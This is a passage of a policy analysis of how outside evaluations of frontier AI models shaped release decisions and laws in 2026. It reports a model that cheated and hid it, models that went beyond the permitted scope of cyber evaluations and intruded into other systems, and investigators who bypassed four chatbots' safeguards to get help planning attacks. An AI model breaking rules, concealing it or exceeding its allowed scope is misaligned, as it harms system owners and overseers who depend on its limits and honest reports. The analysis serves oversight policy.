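The highest of METR's three long-task scores for GPT-5.6 Sol was beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR didn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. R&D World reports that METR nevertheless concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

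METR's judgement supported a release on the question that mattered most under OpenAI's framework, so OpenAI didn't overrule its evaluator by going ahead. The cheating is still an adverse finding, because a model that breaks rules and hides it could do the same in a customer's systems.

METR (2026) published its results on 26 June, the day OpenAI began releasing the model to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the company limited the release at the request of the US government, to which it had shown its plans and the models' capabilities. The government may have relied on its own tests, but OpenAI did not give METR's finding as a reason. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published for the general release on 9 July, OpenAI treated the model as High capability for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and below High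 for AI self-improvement.

As far as outsiders can tell, METR's finding was documented but did not change the launch. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. Readers can't tell whether that review changed anything, which is another reason to be careful about assuming published reports include everything evaluators found.

Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was unavailable to the public under a US export-control directive when OpenAI began its limited release. Anthropic had to comply with the directive, whereas it could have declined an evaluator's advice.

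### Findings about products already on sale

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, covertly tested the released chatbots Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Its investigators met refusals and account suspensions but bypassed each chatbot's safeguards in less than 12 hours. All four supplied information that could help someone plan an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable, though its investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience.

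The four companies replied in writing, and some of their objections were good. Anthropic said that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to compare the chatbots, and GAO agreed. Anthropic also asked whether the chatbots had helped more than an ordinary internet search would have. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own.

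OpenAI did the most to test whether the finding still applied. It reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. GAO did not independently verify this. The other companies said they had strengthened their safeguards since the tests, or that GAO had used earlier models. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* quotes OpenAI making the same point about an "older version of ChatGPT".

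Companies are often right that a test is out of date, but this is rarely a sufficient defence. GAO dated its report 16 October and made it public on 18 November, many months after the tests, and companies replace their models faster than that. But a newer model can have the same weakness, so the age of a test is a reason to repeat it rather than set it aside. OpenAI's rerun is therefore useful, although a model can refuse an old prompt and still be vulnerable to a new one.

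None of these replies shows that GAO's finding changed a product. General improvements made since the tests would probably not meet the Belfer researchers' definition either, and GAO's report came out too late for their sample. But the exchange let readers see the company's objections next to the investigators' answers, which most adverse findings do not offer.

On 3 August 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI that released models from OpenAI and another company had in some cases gone beyond the permitted scope of a cyber evaluation. OpenAI responded with plans for better monitoring during tests, conditions for stopping a test and clearer procedures for reporting incidents. These measures make evaluations safer without making the models less likely to exceed their instructions.

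### Restrictions based on a company's own evidence

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could use the model to secure their software. Anthropic relied mainly on its own evidence, and it restricted access more than any company in the cases above did in response to an outside evaluator.

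In the same month, one company withheld Mythos from the public and another released GPT-5.5, although the two models had similar results on UK AISI's tests. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos in the institute's simulated cyberattacks. Both models failed the same simulated attack on an industrial control system, and both got stuck in the ordinary computer networks that led to it.

Neither company was necessarily wrong, since they could agree about what a model can do and disagree about how well they could control its use. OpenAI thought its safeguards made a public release acceptable. Anthropic also launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. But the case for releasing GPT-5.5 therefore depended on the strength of its safeguards, and UK AISI had found a problem with them and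 had no chance to confirm that the repair worked.

Companies seem to act more readily on their own evidence than on outside findings. An innocent explanation is that they test earlier and more often, so they may already have changed their plans by the time an outsider reports the same problem. Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4 fits this pattern. This timing would also make outside findings look less influential than they are, because a company that agrees with an evaluator can truthfully say it already knew about the problem.

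A less innocent explanation is that when a company imposes a restriction on itself, it chooses the evidence, which customers get access and when the restriction ends. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before release and, as Ticong reported, limited access to selected US organisations.

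## Government testing and audit pledges that companies may decline

Government testers in Britain and the United States depend on companies' consent, so Anthropic could keep Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. In 2026, the US government added an executive order inviting companies to submit their most capable models, and an accord in which six companies promised to work with outside auditors. Companies may decline to take part in either. Refusing may still be risky, because in June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to take two models offline and a government request led OpenAI to limit a launch.

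### The CAISI and UK AISI agreements

The first American agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was still called the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum giving the institute access to major new models before and after public release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute planned to send both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

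Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that companies had still not released. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

The tests focus on national security, especially cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Developers often supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through a task force called TRAINS. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

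The company and officials from several agencies can therefore learn the results, but the public may not. NIST expects the agreements to drive "voluntary product improvements". Its announcement includes no duty to publish a finding, respond to it or hold back a release because of it, so the agreements as announced are weaker than even a rule that requires only disclosure. OpenAI chose to describe the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, but these terms would not have required it to.

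CAISI doesn't need a developer's consent to test a model that anyone can download. For example, it has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026. The assessment appears on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses CAISI's new name. President Trump told federal agencies in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The page also describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government and says its duties include guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. An agency with these duties has reasons to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, though it can still test their models well.

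UK AISI works in much the same way, through repeated rounds of testing and private feedback, but it also publishes some results under its own name. It disclosed the universal jailbreak in its public report on GPT-5.5, which gave OpenAI a reason to explain its fix. UK AISI can do this only for models it can access, and it could test the commercial version of Mythos 5.1 only if Anthropic or one of the vetted customers gave it access.

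### What the June 2026 order asks companies to do

In April 2026, Anthropic's warnings about the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials in Washington. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing models before release.

A developer first asks the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials assess the model's advanced cyber capabilities using a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, then consults other officials and decides whether the model is over the threshold. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn exactly why its model qualified.

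If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences, particularly in critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities. The public might get the model considerably later. Some news reports, including Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, incorrectly described the window as 30 days before public release.

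The order doesn't specify what should happen if the tests go badly, and it states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. When a model crosses the NSA's threshold, the company is only invited to share it, whereas a company's own safety framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model crosses one of its thresholds.

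Suppose a developer plans to release its model to trusted partners on 1 November and gives the government access on 2 October. On 20 October, officials discover that a single prompt defeats the model's cyber safeguards. They can tell the developer, which may fix the problem, but the order would also allow it to release the model unchanged on 1 November. It wouldn't have to tell the public, or even its partners, about the finding.

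The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help a novice make a biological weapon would not qualify. CAISI tests for biological risks under its own agreements, but the order gives it no role. A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to tell Axios' *AI+ Government* why.

### From 90 days to 30

An early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later version was voluntary but gave the government up to 90 days, while technology companies had wanted 14. Trump was due to sign an order in May but called it off, saying he worried that it would weaken America's lead in AI. TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order* cites reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist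 and Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him to warn that the measure would slow innovation.

Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, close to the 20 that AEF-1 and the EU's Code of Practice treat as a reasonable minimum for most evaluations. The companies' 14 days would have allowed only 10. The final window is therefore long enough for a fairly serious test, and longer than most outside evaluators get. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer the government five days and stay within the terms of the order. Ninety days would have left much more time to fix a problem and test the fix, but would have delayed release longer.

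### A framework the public can't read

The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, an official confirmed to CBS News without describing its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios reporting summarised by the Croatian news site tportal (*Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*). Those companies and Meta had still not seen the details of the framework on the day the White House was due to brief them, according to Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Semafor expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way.

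By 10 September, the White House had not published the framework. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review, or say whether one had taken place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said so, calling the process "productive". If a company says nothing, an outsider can't tell whether the government found no problems, found serious ones or never reviewed the model.

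Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because developers could train a model to score below the threshold on a public benchmark, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the government most. These reasons hardly apply to the procedure. The White House could publish how long reviews last, who receives the findings and what it expects companies to do about them. An official told Axios that a document doesn't have to be public just because it isn't classified, as tportal reported, which suggests that the White House could choose to publish at least part of the framework.

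The secrecy may also favour large companies. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that developers of open-source models had largely missed the preview. A small developer would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. This is a particular problem for open-weight models. Testing them before release matters more because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

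Even the companies that know the rules may find a decision hard to challenge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't rely on developers' money, assess the models first, with government agencies still making the final decision. It also recommends public criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none. These changes would make the designation more reliable, but there would still be no conditions on releasing a designated model.

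### Two releases the government restricted

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a bypass method, presumably for the models' safeguards.

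Before the launch, Anthropic reportedly worked with the government to look for security flaws in Fable, and officials did not object to the planned release. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* attributes this account to The Information, a technology news outlet.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models. The order of 2 June had made such cooperation voluntary, but Anthropic agreed to it while two of its main products were under export controls.

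OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-5.6. The Decoder reported that Altman told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview, and that Lutnick warned the company not to proceed without approval from more agencies. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported that Altman publicly said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI made the model generally available about two weeks after the preview began.

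### Pressure without a rule

These cases support the view that voluntary testing is becoming nearly mandatory. According to a legal analysis of the order on Mondaq (2026), participation might prove close to compulsory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk reputational damage and national-security scrutiny. Testing may also become a habit. CAISI had agreements with two companies in 2024 and five by mid-2026, and those agreements survived a change of president. Once a company has set up secure access and assigned staff to work with government testers, the next test is easier to arrange, and refusing it is more noticeable.

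Critics reply that testing alone is not enough. A few weeks before Trump signed the order, Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that review "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight, and that a process designed with the companies under review is not independent enough. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the order but told reporters that the government needed the power to block releases that pose an unacceptable national-security risk. OpenAI itself called for mandatory testing by CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

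The critics understate what voluntary testing can do when a company wants to fix a problem. CAISI had no power to make OpenAI fix the problems it found in ChatGPT Agent, but OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Voluntary testing is much less reliable when the company disagrees with the finding or when acting on it would delay a launch.

The June restrictions show that the government can stop a release, which makes companies more likely to take part in testing, but they don't give any particular finding a predictable effect. Conditional release would require a standard set in advance, and the government published neither a test result nor a threshold. Anthropic had cooperated before the launch and heard no objection, then had to withdraw its models within days.

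A company might conclude from this that good relations with officials matter more than good test results. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models was a likely factor in the order against it. The government has not confirmed this. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had already warned that a government role in choosing early customers could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware reported his warning when Trump signed the order. A published rule that tied restrictions to test results would make such misuse easier to detect.

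American pressure also does little to help testers in other countries. Anthropic promised in June to work with the US government on future releases, and by September it had released Mythos 5.1 without UK AISI having tested it.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists several people who attended the meeting but did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder. Microsoft has agreed to let CAISI test its models but has not joined the accord's pledge on audits.

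The accord describes four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine sets out:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
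- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The third layer is mostly an audit rather than a third-party evaluation. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring works as designed without testing whether a new model can help with a cyberattack. Each company can also choose its own auditor and methods, because the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

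The fourth layer is the most relevant to a release decision. It sends outside findings directly to a board committee, which makes it stronger in one respect than OpenAI's and Anthropic's own earlier rules. Anthropic's policy, for example, doesn't require its executives to pass external feedback to the board. The accord also asks the committee "to ensure any issues identified are remediated" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Read literally, this is stricter than a duty to respond, because the company couldn't satisfy it by explaining why it is leaving a problem alone.

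But for release decisions, the accord only requires a company to consider the auditor's findings. It sets no deadline for fixing a problem, and the company doesn't have to answer the auditor in writing or hold a release until the problem is fixed. A committee could receive a report of a serious weakness, ask for a fix within months and let the launch go ahead the next day.

The document also has no penalties. Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it carries no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify" the measures later, and that they were committed to the measures whether or not the law required them.

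### The charge of "pseudoscience"

The accord was a change of direction for an administration that had distrusted many outside evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism. That movement tries to use evidence and probability to do the most good, and its supporters often favour slowing AI development. Sacks, who attended the lunch where Trump announced the accord, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", according to Eastland. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said of developers, "First and foremost, it is on them to make their products safe."

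Sacks has a point about some tests. METR got no usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Apollo Research's tests of Claude 4.6 could not show how well aligned the model was. But METR and Apollo published these problems themselves, which people practicing pseudoscience usually don't do. The charge of pseudoscience also fits poorly with findings about safeguards, because if an evaluator hands over a prompt that defeats a filter, the company's engineers can run it and see whether it works.

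Leaving safety to developers doesn't avoid the problem of weak tests, because developers use many of the same methods as outside evaluators. If a test is too weak to justify delaying a model when an outsider runs it, the developer can't rely on the same test to justify a release.

### Deadlines for hiring auditors

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December 2026, the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

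| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum in-house standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

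Outsiders can check some of these commitments, such as whether a company has an auditor by 31 December, and missing that date would be embarrassing so soon after a public promise. The commitment on the board is less firm. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a White House statement that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January.

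The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. An auditor that starts on 31 December may have no minimum standards to check the company against until 31 January, which is also the deadline for the board committee to review compliance. The committee may therefore have little or nothing from the auditor to read at its first meeting. A company could release a new model in January, before its auditor had examined anything, and still meet every deadline.

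## What laws on disclosure and audits require

The White House accord has no legal force, but the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that bind AI companies. In Congress, a draft called the Great American AI Act would add federal rules. Only the EU's rules call for an outside test before release. None of these laws makes release depend on test results, although some pending bills would.

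| Law | Must an outsider test the model before release? | Must the company publish the result? | Must the company act on it? | Who can punish failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Yes for companies that sign the Code, with two exceptions | A summary at most; the regulator gets fuller reports | It must weigh the result and tell the regulator whether and how it affected the decision | European Commission: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
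| California, SB 53 | No | A summary of its own risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part | Only if its own framework says so | State attorney general: up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | No | Much as in California | Only if its own framework says so | State attorney general: up to $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No, but an annual compliance audit from 2028 | Much as in California, plus a redacted audit report | Only if its own framework says so | State attorney general: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
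| Great American AI Act (draft) | No, but an audit every six months | Much as in California | No general duty | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day; federal and state attorneys general could seek court orders |

### The EU's requirement and its exceptions

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. According to Nemko Digital's summary, developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) adds a commitment to bring in outside evaluators. Independent experts, including Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code for the European Commission.

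The Code requires companies that sign it to get outside evaluation. Signatories "will ensure" that qualified independent evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, test the model, unless one of two exceptions applies. The Future of Life Institute also reads this as a requirement, though some accounts describe it as only a recommendation.

But signing the Code is voluntary. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security, according to a Commission page that AI for Less Suffering quotes. A developer that hasn't signed must still comply with the Act, but it can try to show that its evaluations are adequate without an outside test. Signing also isn't conclusive evidence that a company has met its legal duties.

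A signatory must finish its full risk assessment, including the outside tests, before it puts the model on the market. This requirement applies to each risk separately, so an outside biology test does not count toward the requirement for cyberattacks. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of large groups or powerful people.

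The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The earlier model must have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment. The exception applies only if the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen and knows of no other change that would materially raise the risk. The new model must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially affect the risk.

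Suppose a new model scores 80% on a hacking benchmark where its predecessor scored 60%, and both score 45% on a biology benchmark. The company would need outside evaluators for cyberattacks but might not need them for biological weapons. This exception sensibly spares companies from repeating tests for minor updates. It should rarely cover every risk of a new flagship model, since companies release those models largely because they are more capable.

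The second exception applies if the company looks for a qualified evaluator early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint one. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could apply quite often, because few organisations do this work.

In both cases, the company decides for itself that the exception applies and explains why to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The company also chooses the evaluator. Anthropic could therefore decline to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 without breaking this commitment, as long as another qualified evaluator tested the model or an exception applied.

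SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to reconcile with the Code because signatories promise to give outside evaluators adequate time. But the Code gives 20 business days as an example rather than a minimum, so OpenAI could argue that four days were enough for a narrow assessment.

### What a signatory must do with the result

The company that plans to launch on the 30th learns two weeks earlier of a prompt that gets the model to help with hacking a hospital in 14 of 20 attempts. If the company is a signatory, it has to include this finding in its assessment of the cyber risk, with a safety margin that allows for people getting around its safeguards. If it judges the risk unacceptable, it can't go ahead until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

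This is a release condition, but the company writes the criteria and decides whether the model meets them. The company could accept the finding, conclude that its other defences are good enough and launch on the 30th. It would have to justify that conclusion in detail in a "Model Report" to the AI Office, and say whether and how outside evaluators' input informed the decision.

The duty to describe the evaluators' influence in a report to the AI Office is stricter than the duty to consider in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own frameworks, because a regulator sees the company's reasoning. It is weaker than a duty to respond, because the company can describe that influence in general terms without answering each finding. The AI Office also may not learn of a finding until launch day, because the company doesn't have to submit the report until it puts the model on the market.

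If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report at launch and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report must give the reasons for going ahead with the release, but the evaluators' reports can wait for the full version. The regulator might therefore read the company's account of a finding up to three weeks before it reads the evaluator's.

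The public gets much less information. Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. A summary needs only a high-level description of the results, so it might omit the figure of 14 in 20.

The Code gives clearer rights to evaluators who test the model after release. The company must give an adequate number of them free access, including to a version with minimal safeguards, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and it normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding. The Code doesn't state these protections for tests before release, when a warning could still affect the launch, but it provides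 that those evaluators should keep control over publishing their findings, subject to existing confidentiality obligations.

### Enforcement in Europe

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce risks, and impose fines. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the Commission has to notice a problem and open a case.

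The European Commission can use its own outside evaluators. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, sets out how companies must give access to their models and how the Commission selects independent experts. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the company's answers to its questions are inadequate, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

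The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. The topics included independent external evaluation, security and the monitoring of models already on sale. The Commission can therefore ask a signatory why no outsider tested a particular model, and fine it for a misleading answer. A request doesn't mean the company has broken the law.

In October, the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' intrusions into other organisations' systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission confirmed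 only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The planned investigations may depend on how far the Act's research exemption extends. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers these incidents, because both happened during testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, say that its rules don't apply to research, testing or development. They see this as a gap that legislators should close.

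The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a company loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports both positions. Bloomberg's sources describe a somewhat different argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

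The Code partly supports the Commission's view, since signatories recognise that they should assess and reduce risks throughout development, including before a model reaches the market. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act if a court decides that the exemption covers testing.

The dispute matters less for an ordinary release than for a model that a company keeps in-house. The New Indian Express also cites Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin who is otherwise critical of the EU's rules, as saying that the Act requires developers to have dealt with a model's safety risks by the time they put it on sale. If the exemption covers testing, though, the Commission might be unable to act on an alarming result until launch, and it might have no power over a model that never launched.

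The Commission's resources may limit it more than the exemption does. The AI Office has about 125 staff for all its work, which Benifei considers far too few. It took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export-control orders. In July, The Next Web reported that the office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to several frontier models. If a regulator first sees a model months after launch, it can do little to prevent a bad release decision, though it can still punish one.

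### Disclosure in California and New York

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a transparency report. The report covers the company's assessment of catastrophic risks and the involvement of outside evaluators. A company can comply by truthfully reporting that no outside evaluator was involved.

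*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies ways to check their claims. The report argues that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, but waiting could leave the public exposed. It describes SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later laws.

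This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but the evidence on outside results may be limited, because a company can report how much outsiders took part without explaining what it did about their findings.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, is much like California's SB 53. The amended Act does not require developers to hire an auditor. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, contrasts both laws with the Illinois law on this point. New York is stricter than California in other ways. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than 15 days, and face higher penalties for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

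### What Illinois adds

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Senate's engrossed text of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, places the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each such company must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

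The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The auditor's report must describe any material departures and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

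The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and test its safeguards. The text sets no minimum, so a company could presumably write that it uses them when it considers this useful. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, but the company can choose what result would stop the release.

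The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The harm must come from a single incident and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight;
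- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The hospital finding might therefore fall outside the Illinois law, even if an attack could kill more than 50 patients, because a person would be directing the model. The same may be true of UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5, since much of the danger is that it helps human hackers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the California and New York laws define catastrophic risk in largely the same way. The EU's Code is broader because its definition of cyber risk includes making sophisticated attacks much easier for malicious people.

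An outside finding could carry more legal weight under the provision that bars companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks. If an evaluator showed a company that its biology safeguards fail, and the company then announced that they are effective, the evaluator's report would help the attorney general prove that the statement was misleading and that the company knew it. The company could defend itself by showing that it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds. It could also avoid the problem by making weaker claims about its safeguards.

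### Why a compliance audit does little for a particular release

A compliance audit establishes only whether the company did what its framework requires, which may be very little. Suppose the company's framework requires a safety committee to review outside findings before each release. The committee meets on the 28th, discusses the jailbreak for ten minutes and approves the launch. An auditor who reads the minutes would confirm that the company met this requirement, without having to run the prompt or judge whether ten minutes was enough. If the framework didn't mention outside findings, the company could ignore the report and still comply with it.

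The audit would also usually come too late to affect the decision to release a model. The Illinois text requires a company to hire an auditor each year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. OpenAI released four models between April and November 2026, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. A single annual audit could have covered all four, but a report in December would have come after every release.

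Audits can still improve later releases. If an auditor discovered that third-party evaluation results never reached the executives who approved a launch, the company could fix this before releasing its next model, and the published report would put pressure on it to do so.

The Illinois law also makes previously voluntary promises legally enforceable. If a company writes that it will not release a model until an outside evaluator has confirmed a fix, and then releases it anyway, the attorney general can seek a penalty, and the audit makes the violation much more likely to be noticed.

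But this gives companies a reason to promise less. A framework full of phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" is easy to comply with, and the company can rewrite it at any time as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty for a first violation is also only $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to need an audit and could easily be less than the cost of delaying a release by a few days.

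### The federal draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would require large developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" within a year of the act becoming law and every six months after that. Illinois sets some qualifications for auditors but does not license them, which is the main difference in who does the work. California's SB 813 also proposes assessors of this kind.

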